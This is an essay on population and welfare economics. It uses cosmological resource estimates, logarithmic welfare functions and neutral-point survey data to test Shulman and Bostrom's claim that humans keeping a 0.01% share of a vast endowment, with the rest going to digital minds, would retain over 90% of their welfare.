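# Logarithmic welfare and the value of a tiny share of a vast endowment

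## Vast endowments, digital minds and welfare functions

Logarithmic welfare is the assumption that each doubling of a person's resources adds the same amount to how well that person's life goes. Under this assumption, if the total to be divided is enormous, humans could take one ten-thousandth of it, leave the rest to others, and end up nearly as well off as if they had kept everything. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, proposed a split of this kind, with 99.99% going to minds that run on computers, and guessed that humans might find it at least 90% as desirable as having it all. Their guess depends on the size of the total and on a claim about how human welfare grows with resources, which nobody has tested at anywhere near that scale.

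### How much there is to divide

Physics puts an upper limit on the total. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so distant galaxies eventually recede beyond the reach of any signal from here. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, uses the term "affectable universe" for the region that a signal leaving today could still reach. It is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, in today's distances, and it contains fewer than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can currently observe. Estimates of its edge differ slightly, but the difference is trivial next to the other uncertainties. *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places the edge at a redshift (a measure of how far expansion has stretched a galaxy's light) of about 1.8, and *A Map of the Universe* places it at 1.69. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, takes the number of galaxies inside, about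 20 billion, from Ord's book *The Precipice*.

Reaching all 20 billion galaxies would take ships that move at almost the speed of light. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated how many galaxies a civilisation could reach by launching small self-replicating probes once and letting them coast. Probes launched at 99% of light speed could reach about 4.1 billion galaxies, compared with 760 million at 80% and 116 million at 50%. Roughly halving the launch speed therefore cuts the number by a factor of about 36, partly because volume grows with the cube of distance and partly because the expansion of space slows a coasting probe. A ship that maintains its speed does better. According to *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022), a ship that forever holds a fraction v of light speed gets v times as far as light would, so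 at half the speed of light it can still reach an eighth of the volume. Armstrong and Sandberg count only "bright" galaxies, which helps explain why even their fastest probes reach far fewer than 20 billion.

The launch would take surprisingly little energy by their estimates. If each probe carried a 30-gram replicator, a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun would need at most six hours to collect enough energy to launch probes to every reachable galaxy. With a 500-ton replicator, it would need up to 11,400 years. None of this hardware exists, and the calculation shows only that known physics allows it.

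Newberry then estimated how many lives the stars could support. For biological humans, he multiplied 11 billion people on Earth by about two billion, the ratio of the Sun's total output to the part that supports life on Earth. For digital minds, which run on computers, he assumed that each uses 20 watts, about as much as a human brain, and that 1% of the available sunlight or starlight goes to them.

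| Region | Biological lives per century | Digital lives per century |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Solar System | 10^19 | 10^23 |
| Milky Way | 10^25 | 10^34 |
| Affectable universe | 10^35 | 10^44 |

The last two biological figures look like mistakes. Multiplying the Solar System figure by 100 billion stars gives 10^30, not 10^25, and the error carries over to the figure for the affectable universe, which is also too low by five orders of magnitude. The digital figures don't have this problem.

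Counting lives over the whole future adds more guesswork, because the total depends on how long that future lasts. Newberry estimates 10^45 biological and 10^54 digital lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives 10^35 and 10^58, and Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-additive axiologies in large worlds*, cite an earlier Bostrom estimate of 10^32 and 10^52. Newberry's figure is thus ten orders of magnitude above the 2014 one for biological lives and four below it for digital lives. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about the resources each life needs. Bostrom allowed each star system an average of a billion people per century, which is less than almost every estimate of what Earth alone can support. For digital minds, he started from the computing power that a mature technology might extract from a star, which implies far less than 20 watts per mind.

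These totals also leave out several factors, some of them larger than the disagreements between the totals. Newberry notes that stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light. A civilisation that fed matter into black holes might get far more energy from it. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković argue in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that a civilisation which waited for the universe to cool could do 10^30 times as much computation. Other factors would lower the totals. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) considers civilisations that spread across many galaxies and use up the resources of each one they enter. If any exist, part of the 20 billion is already taken. Ord's limits also hold only if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts, which he regards as well supported but not settled.

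### Two reference endowments

For a question about shares, it is simpler to count power than lives, because power is a flow and so the length of the future doesn't affect the calculation. Let R be the endowment, all the resources to be divided, and s the share one party receives. Let x be the power one person uses, and x0 the zero point, the level of resources at which a life is neither good nor bad for the one living it.

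Food energy can serve as a proxy for the zero point. A person needs about 100 watts of it (a little over 2,000 kilocalories a day), so 8 billion people need about 8 × 10^11 watts. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, which is 4.8 × 10^14 times as much. Rounding up gives the smaller reference endowment, where R is 10^15 times what today's humanity needs to reach the zero point.

The larger one is the output of all reachable stars. Twenty billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each would hold 2 × 10^21 stars, and *A Map of the Universe* gives the same number for the stars that our radio signals will ever pass. Most stars are dimmer than the Sun, though, and the same paper puts the average star at about 0.05 of the Sun's luminosity in blue light, which would make their combined output about that of 10^20 Suns. A multiplier between 10^20 and 10^21 gives an R between 5 × 10^34 and 5 × 10^35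 times humanity's need, so 10^35 is a fair round number.

Both figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. The larger one is generous, because ships would reach the furthest galaxies only after many of today's brighter stars had burnt out, so nobody could use the full 10^35 at one moment. The 100 watts also makes both figures larger, since it covers food but not the farmland, buildings or anything else needed to keep a person fed. Newberry's Solar System population implies nearly 20 million watts of sunlight per person, because he in effect allots each human a share of the Earth's whole energy supply. Using that as the zero point would shrink the two endowments to about 10^10 and 10^30.

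### Digital minds

In this argument, a digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and is assumed to have welfare of its own. One version is a simulation of a particular person who lives in a virtual environment and reacts to virtual hunger and weather as the original would. Holden Karnofsky takes this as his central case in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, though he also allows for entities quite unlike humans. Shulman and Bostrom consider digital minds more broadly. They expect that some could be "super-beneficiaries", beings far more efficient than humans at turning resources into their own welfare, for instance because they run thousands of times faster.

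Whether any AI system has welfare is unsettled. Shulman and Bostrom assume that an AI with a suitable design could be conscious, and add that on some accounts a being can matter morally without consciousness. Newberry treats digital persons as less likely than artificial general intelligence, because a system could do everything a human worker does and still have no welfare. The argument about small shares therefore depends on digital minds having welfare. If none ever does, a human who gives up 99.99% of the endowment still loses little, but no digital mind benefits.

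### The logarithm and its relatives

A welfare function describes how an individual's welfare depends on the resources they use. The logarithmic one goes back to a 1738 paper on the measurement of risk by the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. He wanted to explain why sensible people would pay only a modest price to play a game in which a coin is tossed until the first head and the prize doubles with every toss, even though the average prize is infinite. He proposed that people care about what money does for them, and that the benefit of a small gain is inversely proportional to what a person already owns.

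Adding up these shrinking benefits gives the logarithm. If an extra bit of resources dx adds dx/x to welfare, then the total from the zero point up to x is

w(x) = ln(x/x0)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At x = x0 welfare is zero, and below that it is negative. Each doubling adds ln 2, or about 0.69, whether it takes a person from 100 watts to 200 or from a billion watts to two billion. Welfare never stops growing, but it grows very slowly. (Bernoulli measured gains from the wealth a person starts with. Putting x0 in its place turns his measure of gains into a measure of how good the life is.) He called his rule highly probable and had no measurements behind it.

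The logarithm is one member of a family that economists use a great deal. The members differ in a single number, the curvature η (eta), which says how fast extra resources lose value: doubling a person's resources divides the benefit of one further unit by 2^η. For any η other than 1 the welfare function is

w(x) = [(x/x0)^(1−η) − 1] / (1 − η)

and as η approaches 1 this becomes ln(x/x0). With η = 0 it is linear: welfare is x/x0 − 1, so that at high levels twice the resources give practically twice the welfare. With any η above 1 it saturates, which means that welfare approaches a ceiling of 1/(η − 1) that no amount of resources can exceed. Values between 0 and 1 give functions that flatten as they rise, yet still outgrow the logarithm in the end.

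A small example shows how far apart these are. Take someone who has 10, 100 or 1,000 times the zero-point resources.

| Welfare function | x = 10 x0 | x = 100 x0 | x = 1,000 x0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (η = 0) | 9 | 99 | 999 |
| Logarithmic (η = 1) | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Saturating (η = 2) | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

Suppose this person's resources fall from 1,000 times the zero point to 100 times. They lose about 90% of their welfare if welfare is linear in resources, a third if it is logarithmic, and under 1% if it follows the saturating function.

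The table supports comparisons along a row, but not down a column. At 1,000 x0, the figures of 999 for a being with linear welfare and 6.9 for a human with logarithmic welfare don't show that the being is better off. Shulman and Bostrom point out that, in the standard theory of utility, an agent's choices fix its utility function only up to a change of scale and a shift up or down, so those choices don't determine how one agent's units compare with another's. The percentages also depend on where zero lies, which choices alone don't settle either. If the life at x0 counted as +5 instead of 0, the logarithmic loss would be about a fifth instead of a third.

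### From one life to a whole outcome

Unlike a welfare function, a value function assigns a number to how good an outcome is overall, given everyone who exists in it and their levels of welfare. Tarsney and Thomas describe several. On the total view, value is the sum of everyone's welfare. On the average view, it is that sum divided by the number of people. A prioritarian transforms each person's welfare with a function that rises more slowly at higher levels of welfare, then adds up the results, so a given gain counts for more when it goes to someone badly off.

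The choice between the total and average views can change which option is better, even when everyone agrees on how much welfare each person would have. In an example from Tarsney and Thomas, ten billion people each have a welfare of 1. One option raises all of them to 2, and the other creates some number of new people with a welfare of 1.5. The total view favours creating the new people if there are more than about 6.7 billion of them, because their combined welfare then exceeds the ten billion units that the first option adds. The average view always favours the first option, because it raises the average to 2, while adding new people can never bring the average above 1.5.

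A party can therefore have logarithmic welfare and still value resources linearly. If its resources grow tenfold and the existing people share the increase equally, each of them gains 2.3 units of welfare. If the increase instead supports new people at the same standard of living, both the population and total welfare become ten times as large, provided those lives are above the zero point. Someone who holds the total view would prefer to add people whenever the existing population is reasonably well off, and would see no reason to stop at a ten-thousandth of the endowment.

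## What a small share is worth when each doubling adds equal welfare

People who care mainly about their own lives have much less use for a vast endowment than people who hold the total view. Shulman and Bostrom tried to satisfy both with a single division. They compared three policies:

- (A) humans get 100% of the resources
- (B) super-beneficiaries get 100%
- (C) super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%

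For a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible sum of welfare, B is the best of the three policies and C is approximately 99.99% as good. From what they call an ordinary human perspective, A is best and C "may also be 90+% as desirable". Because C is nearly as good as the best policy by both standards, they would accept a lower chance of A and of B in return for a better chance of C. One of their reasons is that people could be wrong about morality, and C does well whichever standard is right. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) restates the three policies with the same two percentages.

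If value is proportional to resources, the 99.99% figure follows easily, since 99.99% of the resources produces 99.99% of the value. The super-beneficiaries' efficiency doesn't affect this figure, because it multiplies the value of B and C alike. The 90+% figure needs an argument, because humans would be giving up 99.99% of the resources and keeping at least nine-tenths of what they wanted.

### What the argument assumes

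Shulman and Bostrom support the 90+% figure with a single clause about the astronomical wealth that digital minds would make possible. Spelled out, the argument needs at least these premises:

1. The endowment is enormous compared with what humans need.
2. It is the same size under all three policies.
3. Each person's welfare rises more and more slowly as that person's resources grow.
4. Humans spend their share on a fixed population instead of multiplying to use it up.
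5. Humans keep their share once they have it.

They cite two older papers for the size of the endowment. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, counted about 10^13 stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. At 10^10 biological humans per star, that is room for 10^23 people, more than 10^13 times as many as are alive today. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, instead modelled growth in an economy where computers eventually do most jobs and wages can then fall. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed later models and found that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth and shrink workers' share of income. Humans in such an economy could hardly earn their 0.01% as wages, so it would have to come from property or transfers.

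The small share is also no use until the wealth exists. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) puts world output in 2017 at $81 trillion. Dividing 0.01% of that among 7.6 billion people gives each about a dollar a year. The paper calculates that 5% of world output could pay everyone $40,000 a year if the economy grew 50- to 75-fold, which takes about six doublings. For 0.01% to pay as much, the economy would have to grow about 37,500-fold, or 15 doublings. Output per person doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace 15 doublings would take five centuries. Hanson has argued that doublings could come every year or even every month once machines reach human level, which would cut the wait to 15 years at most.

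Assuming that all three policies divide the same total is harmless in the long run, because physics fixes the amount of resources available, but it matters while the economy is still growing. Digital minds would do much of the work, so humans who kept everything and created no digital minds would own all of a smaller total. If the economy under C were 100 times as large as under A, humans with 0.01% of it would have a hundredth of what they would have under A, rather than a ten-thousandth. If it were 10,000 times as large, they would have as much as under A.

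The argument depends mostly on its premise about individual welfare, but Shulman and Bostrom state no welfare function for humans. David Mathers pointed this out in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post for the research group Arb. He presumed they meant that extra resources help people less once they have a high standard of living, but found it hard to be sure, and he noticed some tension with Bostrom's earlier work.

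In 2003 Bostrom accepted that extra wealth adds little in today's world, where Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means. But he thought advanced technology might change this, because resources could then buy a longer life and greater mental powers, and he saw no clear reason why their value must fall off sharply. *Superintelligence 28*, a summary of a chapter of his 2014 book, includes the same caveat and gives the example of buying more time instead of entertainments one has no time for. If human welfare were proportional to resources, 0.01% of the endowment would be worth 0.01% of the whole. Mathers found no outright contradiction, since Bostrom was tentative both times. Still, changing the assumption about how welfare depends on resources can reduce the value of the human side of the bargain from over 90% to almost nothing.

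### The gain and the fraction

The logarithm is one way to fill the gap. Suppose N people share humanity's part of the endowment equally. If humanity's share is s, each person gets sR/N, and each has a welfare of

w(s) = ln(sR / (N·x0))

Humanity as a whole needs N·x0, about 8 × 10^11 watts, to reach the zero point. R divided by this need is 10^15 or 10^35 in the two reference endowments. From here on, x0 stands for the combined need. The share s then gives each person welfare of ln(sR/x0), and the whole endowment would give each person ln(R/x0).

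The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so ln(sR/x0) equals ln(R/x0) − ln(1/s). Subtracting one welfare level from the other gives the gain from moving from the share to the whole:

w(1) − w(s) = ln(1/s)

The gain doesn't depend on the size of the endowment, the zero point or the number of people. For s = 0.01% it is ln 10,000, or about 9.2 units, whether the endowment is a star or every reachable galaxy. The result also holds if humans don't split their share equally. As long as each person keeps the same fraction of whatever humanity gets, everyone's resources grow 10,000-fold and everyone gains 9.2 units.

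Dividing one welfare level by the other gives the fraction of the whole's welfare that the share already provides:

w(s) / w(1) = 1 − ln(1/s) / ln(R/x0)

This time the fraction depends on R and x0. The formula contains a ratio of two logarithms, so any base works, and base ten makes the arithmetic easy. If R is 10^n times x0 and s is 0.01%, the fraction is 1 − 4/n.

| R/x0 | Welfare from 0.01% | Welfare from everything | Gain | Fraction |
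|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 0 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 0% |
| 10^15 (the Sun) | 25.3 | 34.5 | 9.2 | 73% |
| 10^35 (all reachable stars) | 71.4 | 80.6 | 9.2 | 89% |
| 10^40 | 82.9 | 92.1 | 9.2 | 90% |

The top row shows the smallest endowment the argument can work with. When the endowment is 10,000 times humanity's need, one ten-thousandth of it leaves everyone exactly at the zero point, and with any less their lives would be worse than neutral. The fraction of welfare people get also depends on how humans divide their share. At the smaller scale, someone who gets a thousandth of the average has 67% of the welfare that the whole endowment would bring them, instead of 73%. At the larger scale, they have 88% instead of 89%.

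### Does 0.01% give 90%?

With logarithmic welfare, one ten-thousandth of an endowment of 10^n provides a fraction 1 − 4/n of the welfare that the whole endowment would. This fraction reaches 90% when n is 40, but an endowment of 10^40 is 100,000 times the output of all reachable stars, so the same share of that output provides slightly less than 90%. For a different share s, the endowment must be (1/s)^10 to reach 90%, so halving the share makes the required endowment about a thousand times larger.

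A figure of 89% is close enough to "90+%" for a guess, but 73% isn't. Bostrom's supercluster, with room for 10^23 biological humans, corresponds to an n of about 13, which gives only 69%. By the same formula, humans would need about 3% of the Sun's output, or 0.03% of the output of all reachable stars, to reach 90%. The first share is over 300 times what policy C gives them, and the second is roughly three times.

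For the 90+% figure to hold, another assumption would have to change. The endowment could be larger than either reference value, for instance if a civilisation could do 10^30 times as much computation by waiting for the universe to cool, and if that counts as 10^30 times the resources. The zero point could be lower, though at the larger scale it would have to fall to about a thousandth of a watt per person. Or human welfare could saturate. With the saturating function from the previous section (η = 2), the welfare from 0.01% of the Sun's output is only about one part in 100 billion less than the welfare from all of it, so "90+%" would be far too low.

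Some earlier work suggests that Bostrom had in mind something closer to saturation than to logarithmic welfare. In 2018, he and his colleagues wrote that a small fraction of a vastly larger economy could "nearly max out many values" that have diminishing returns, at least over reasonable ranges of spending, whereas a logarithm has no maximum. They also considered an extremely rich state deciding how much foreign aid to give, and thought it might hardly matter whether the state gave 0.1%, 1% or 10%, as long as it didn't give 0%. They call a future that guarantees such minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimous", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity.

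If welfare is logarithmic, avoiding a zero share is by far the most important thing, but the choice between 0.1% and 10% still matters. If the endowment is the output of all reachable stars, a 0.1% share gives a person 73.7 units of welfare and a 10% share gives 78.3, while a person with nothing dies and loses all of it. Each tenfold increase in the share adds 2.3 units, however rich the recipients already are.

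Bostrom and Shulman also list minimum levels that humans might reasonably expect, from the easiest to defend to the hardest. Everyone should have access to a fantastically good life. Everyone should have at least one quadrillionth (10^-15) of the resources in the accessible universe. Humanity as it exists now should control a significant fraction of the total, for example 10%. A quadrillionth sounds like nothing, but for one person it would be the output of at least 100,000 Suns. Eight billion such portions add up to 0.0008% of the endowment, about a twelfth of what policy C allows. Logarithmic welfare gives these values:

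| Humanity's share | Fraction of full welfare at 10^15 | Fraction at 10^35 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 97% |
| 1% | 87% | 94% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 91% |
| 0.01% (policy C) | 73% | 89% |
| 0.0008% (a quadrillionth each) | 66% | 85% |

With logarithmic welfare, people have a self-interested reason to ask for 10% instead of 0.01%, because the larger share is worth 6.9 more units to each person. They would have no such reason if welfare saturated early. A total utilitarian would have to give up almost a tenth of the endowment to provide the larger share.

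### Small in proportion, large in absolute terms

At the scale of all reachable stars, humans forgo only 11% of welfare under policy C, but that loss is large in absolute terms. Going from 0.01% to the whole endowment multiplies a person's resources by 10,000, which is 13.3 doublings. If each doubling adds the same amount of welfare, this is worth as much as a rise in income from $1,000 to $10 million a year. It is also more than the entire welfare of someone living at 1,000 times the zero point, which is 6.9 units.

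Both descriptions are correct. The gain is small as a percentage only because the ten-thousandth is worth so much. The first ten-thousandth of the Sun's output gives each person 25.3 units, and the remaining 9,999 together add 9.2. Mathers's *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* promises humans "a very high standard of living" without giving a percentage. This weaker claim holds with logarithmic welfare and an endowment of either reference size. A person with 25 units is far better off than anyone alive today, even though they could have had 34.5.

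The absolute gain is also more robust than the percentage. The percentage depends on the size of the endowment and the location of the zero point, both of which are uncertain by many orders of magnitude, while the 9.2 units depend only on the share and the logarithm. So the logarithmic case for policy C has to rest on how humans' gain compares with what the other side would lose, not on humans having almost nothing left to gain.

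Suppose humans moved from policy C to policy A and took the remaining 99.99%. For a party whose value is proportional to resources, the loss grows in step with the endowment. To put numbers on it, assume that the resources would otherwise have run digital minds at 20 watts each. The two reference endowments come to about 8 × 10^26 and 8 × 10^46 watts. (Rounding makes the smaller one about twice the Sun's actual output.)

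| If humans take everything instead of 0.01% | R = 10^15 | R = 10^35 |
|---|---|---|
| Each human gains | 9.2 units | 9.2 units |
| Gain as a fraction of full human welfare | 27% | 11% |
| Digital minds that never run | 4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^45 |

With the larger endowment, which is 10^20 times the smaller, the digital side loses 10^20 times as many minds, but each human gains no more. Giving humans their 0.01% takes up room for 4 × 10^21 digital minds with the smaller endowment and 4 × 10^41 with the larger. A total utilitarian would regret losing those minds, but would regret losing 10,000 times as many far more.

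Humans could also have the part of the endowment that suits them best. Bostrom and Shulman observe that, on total views, it doesn't matter where or when good things happen, so whatever influence those views get might mostly affect distant galaxies in the far future. People who want to enjoy their wealth soon could take the nearest stars. If all 20 billion galaxies in the affectable universe were within reach, a 0.01% share would be about two million galaxies, and could include the Milky Way.

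This doesn't settle how many units of human welfare equal the welfare of one digital mind. But for any finite exchange rate, however favourable to humans, once the endowment is large enough, 9.2 units for each of eight billion people is worth less than what the other side would lose.

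## The zero point and the baseline for comparison

If welfare is logarithmic and is zero at bare subsistence, 0.01% of the Sun's output gives humans 73% of the welfare that the whole output would give them. The percentage comes from dividing 25.3 units by 34.5, both measured from zero welfare, so it depends on where zero is set. Temperature ratios also depend on the zero point. A day at 20°C is not twice as warm as a day at 10°C, since in Fahrenheit those days are at 68 and 50 degrees. But a rise from 10°C to 30°C is twice a rise from 10°C to 20°C on both scales, because ratios of temperature changes don't depend on the zero point.

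### What an added constant changes

Adding a constant k to everyone's welfare, so that w(x) = ln(x/x0) + k, moves the zero point. With k = 4.6 the zero falls to a hundredth of x0, and with k = −4.6 it rises to a hundred times x0.

Adding a constant k to everyone's welfare changes no choice as long as the same people exist in every option, except for prioritarians. An option that gives a person more welfare than another still does when both rise by k. Choices under risk stay the same too, because the expected welfare of every gamble, which is the average of its possible results weighted by their probabilities, also rises by k. If N people exist in every option, every total rises by Nk. Prioritarians' choices can change because the weight they give a gain depends on the recipient's level of welfare, which the constant changes.

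The percentage does change with k. For the smaller endowment it is (25.3 + k)/(34.5 + k), which is 69% when k is −4.6 and 0% when k is −25.3. It reaches the 90% that Shulman and Bostrom guessed only if k is about 58. A life at bare subsistence would then be worth about 58 units, more than the 34.5 that the Sun's entire output could add to it.

Adding a constant to welfare doesn't change the ratios of differences, because the constant cancels when we subtract one welfare level from another. Going from 0.01% to everything adds 9.2 units and going from 1% to everything adds 4.6, so the larger gain is worth twice the smaller one wherever zero lies. For a person who maximises expected welfare, 1% for certain is therefore as good as a coin toss between 0.01% and everything, whatever constant we add.

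Any percentage of this kind therefore depends on the share, the whole endowment, and the baseline that counts as zero welfare. If the baseline is 10^m times x0, a 0.01% share of the smaller endowment gives (11 − m)/(15 − m) of the whole endowment's welfare above the baseline. For the larger endowment, the fraction is (31 − m)/(35 − m). Raising the baseline lowers both fractions.

### Candidates for the baseline

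The reference endowments use 100 watts of food energy both as the level that keeps a person alive and as the point where life is neither good nor bad. A person could be adequately fed and still have a life that isn't worth living, so the neutral point could be higher. Today's standard of living is another possible baseline. World energy use averages roughly 2,400 watts per person, or 24 times x0, and Americans use close to 10,000 watts. A fourth possible baseline is what humans would get if nobody agreed on a division.

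| Baseline | Question it answers | R = 10^15 | R = 10^35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare subsistence (x0) | How much of the welfare above mere survival do humans get? | 73% | 89% |
| Neutral life, if that takes 100 times x0 | How much of the good in a life do humans get? | 69% | 88% |
| Today's average (24 times x0) | How much of the possible improvement on the present do humans get? | 71% | 88% |
| No agreement, and humans keep 10^-10 of the endowment | How much of what an agreement could give humans do they get? | 60% | 60% |
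| No agreement, and humans keep 0.01% | The same | 0% | 0% |

Whether the zero point is subsistence, a neutral life or today's standard of living hardly matters, because all three are tiny compared with what even a small share provides. Making the zero point 100 times higher lowers the fraction by only four percentage points at the smaller endowment and by less than one at the larger.

What humans would get without an agreement matters much more. A share of 10^-10 of the smaller endowment is about 8 × 10^16 watts, roughly half the sunlight that strikes the Earth. Humans who kept their planet and got nothing else would be in about this position, with ten million watts each. A 0.01% share of the endowment would take them 60% of the way, in welfare, from there to owning everything. If they kept the same planet while others divided all reachable stars, the figure would be 87%, because the Earth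 would be a far smaller part of the total. When the baseline is a fixed share instead of a fixed quantity, the size of the endowment cancels out, so the 60% in the table is the same in both columns.

If humans would get 0.01% anyway, an agreement that gives them 0.01% is worth nothing to them. If they could get 1% without it, they would lose 4.6 units by accepting, as much as they could gain by going from 1% to everything. Shulman and Bostrom's percentage compares policy C with policy A and doesn't include a baseline. It is useful for asking how good a human life would be under each policy. A person deciding whether to sign an agreement needs to compare it with what they would get without it, which is the fallback in bargaining theory.

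### Estimating the neutral level from risks to life

Economists need a zero point whenever they compare longer lives with richer ones. According to Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, Becker, Philipson and Soares (2005) concluded in *The Quantity and Quality of Life and the Evolution of World Inequality* that gains in longevity had been roughly as important to welfare as gains in consumption. The usual evidence is the value of a statistical life, which is the total people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death that add up to one life. In Hall and Jones's example, lowering one person's risk by one in a thousand costs $2,000, so doing this for a thousand people saves one life on average and costs $2 million.

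In the simplest version of their model, welfare over a lifetime is the number of years lived multiplied by the welfare of each year, and welfare after death is zero. Adding a constant to the welfare of each year now changes choices, because it makes an extra year more valuable compared with extra consumption. A year of life is worth its welfare divided by the welfare that one more dollar would add. If x is a person's consumption in dollars a year and welfare is logarithmic, this comes to

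value of a year = x · ln(x/x0)

so the value of a year, counted in years of consumption, is ln(x/x0). Anyone who knows it can solve for x0.

Jones and Klenow (2016), in the appendix to *Beyond GDP?*, used logarithmic welfare and set the constant so that an American life was worth $6 million in 2007. They then valued a 40-year-old's life in 13 countries. The US value was $5.86 million, or 170 times what a 40-year-old consumes in a year. Spread over about 40 remaining years, this makes each year of life worth about 4.2 years of consumption. With logarithmic welfare, the average American then consumes about 70 times the neutral level, which puts that level near $500 a year. In India, where the value was 53 years of consumption and a 40-year-old had about 33 years left to live, the same calculation gives about $400. These estimates are rough because Jones and Klenow also allow for economic growth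 and leisure. But they are close to the World Bank's extreme poverty line of the time, $1.25 a day or about $456 a year, which suggests that placing the neutral point near subsistence is at least reasonable.

The estimate is imprecise because it depends heavily on the assumed value of a statistical life. Hall and Jones cite values from about $2 million to $9 million. For an American with the same consumption and the same 40 years left, $2 million implies a neutral level, x0, of about $8,000 a year, and $9 million implies about $50. The logarithm grows so slowly that a modest change in the value of a year requires a large change in x0, so a 4.5-fold difference in the value of a life becomes a 160-fold difference in the neutral level.

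The neutral level also depends on the curvature of the welfare function. Hall and Jones's main case has a curvature of 2, so welfare approaches a ceiling as consumption rises. The simple version of that model, applied to an American whose life is valued at $5.86 million, gives a neutral level of about $6,600 a year, 13 times the logarithmic estimate of about $500. The average Indian in Jones and Klenow's data consumes about $2,100 a year and would then have welfare well below zero. Both estimates extrapolate from people who consume about $34,500 a year, and nobody has observed how Americans would value their lives at $500 or $6,600.

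None of this changes the human percentages much. If $500 a year corresponds to the 100-watt proxy, raising the zero point from $50 to $8,000 a year lowers the percentage for a 0.01% share of the smaller endowment from 75% to 71%.

### Asking people

Researchers try to find the zero directly with surveys, many of which ask people to pick a point on a life satisfaction scale from 0 to 10. In 2022, for instance, the German Socio-Economic Panel, a large household survey, asked respondents how low their own satisfaction would have to be for them to rate their life as "not worth living". Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, collected eight estimates from the literature for the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that compares charities by their effect on wellbeing.

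| What the survey asked about | Neutral point (0–10) | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| The point at which life is worse than dying | 0.56 | 70, Ghana and Kenya |
| The point at which life is no longer worth living | 1.26 | 79, UK |
| Trading length of life against quality | 2.00 | 75, UK |
| Policies that save people from dying | 2.39 | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK |
| Preferring to be alive rather than dead | 2.49 | 35, probably UK |
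| Policies that save people from non-existence | 2.54 | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK |
| The balance between satisfied and dissatisfied | 5.30 | 128, UK |
| The minimum acceptable for living an extra year | 6.05 | 101, probably UK |

The average is 2.82, or 2.58 with larger samples weighted more heavily. Two questions put to 1,800 people carry 88% of the weight in the second average. The UK Treasury's guidance uses the figure of 2.00, from an unpublished study with 75 respondents.

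Averaging the answers doesn't help much, because the surveys differ mainly in what they measure. The six questions about death, non-existence or a life worth living all give answers below 3, while the other two give answers above 5. Samuelsson, Dupret and colleagues (2023), in *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, asked both kinds of question in the same pilot study and got 1.26 and 5.30. They define the neutral point as the level equivalent to non-existence, which fits the lower answers better.

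Dupret and Plant find problems with every simple rule for setting the zero point. Setting it at 5, the middle of the scale, seems natural because someone there is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied, but it implies that extending the lives of the many people around the world who report less than 5 is harmful. Setting it at 0 implies that no life could be bad, even one of constant agony, because nobody can report a negative number. Any point in between avoids both extremes but lacks a theory to justify it. They also suggest that the right zero point may depend on what wellbeing is. If wellbeing is happiness, the zero point is where a person is neither happy nor unhappy. If it is a person's own judgement of their life, each person may be entitled to set their own zero point. The two views could fit together if people who report a satisfaction of about 2 tend to be neither happy nor unhappy.

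To use these answers to divide resources, we would have to convert points on a scale into resources. Suppose that each doubling of resources adds half a point. The gap of 5.5 points between the lowest and highest estimates is then 11 doublings, a factor of about 2,000. If the lowest answer corresponded to x0 and the highest to 2,000 times x0, the fraction at the smaller endowment would fall from 73% to 66%.

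### Close to nothing

Logarithmic welfare falls without limit as x approaches zero, because each tenfold cut in resources subtracts 2.3 units, however little is left. At zero it is undefined. Taken literally, the function implies that a gamble with any chance of leaving a person nothing, even one in a trillion, is worse than any guaranteed positive share. It also implies that if one person got nothing, humanity's total welfare would be minus infinity, however much the other eight billion people received.

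A person without enough food dies, and death isn't an infinitely bad life. The logarithm should apply only to people with enough to survive, and death needs a finite value of its own. Hall and Jones set it at zero, the same as a neutral life. If one person then starves while everyone else lives on a share of 0.01%, total welfare falls by 25.3 units, out of about 200 billion. Since x is a flow of energy, these are units per year of life, and the loss continues for as long as the person would otherwise have lived.

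Other values than zero are also defensible. Dupret and Plant include the grief of those left behind when they calculate the benefit of saving a life. Someone could think that human extinction is worse than a neutral life for everyone. If they valued extinction at −10 units per person and feared it would happen without an agreement, 0.01% of the Sun's output would bring humans 79% of the way from extinction to owning everything, instead of 73%.

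A high zero creates the opposite problem. If a neutral life takes 100 times subsistence, a person at bare subsistence has a welfare of −4.6 and would be better off dead. Jones and Klenow found a milder form of this problem. Some of their parameter values gave people in the poorest countries negative welfare in some periods of life. They warn that this may understate how well off those countries are, and they also note that a life can include some bad periods and still be good overall. In Malawi, a 40-year-old's life was worth only 12.6 years of consumption, so the average person there was at less than twice the neutral level.

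Survey answers from poor countries are some evidence against a high zero point. Respondents in Ghana and Kenya put the point at which life becomes worse than dying at 0.56 on the scale, the lowest of the eight estimates. With 70 respondents this proves little, but they were far better placed to judge a life on a few dollars a day than an economist extrapolating from American wages.

### When the number of lives can vary

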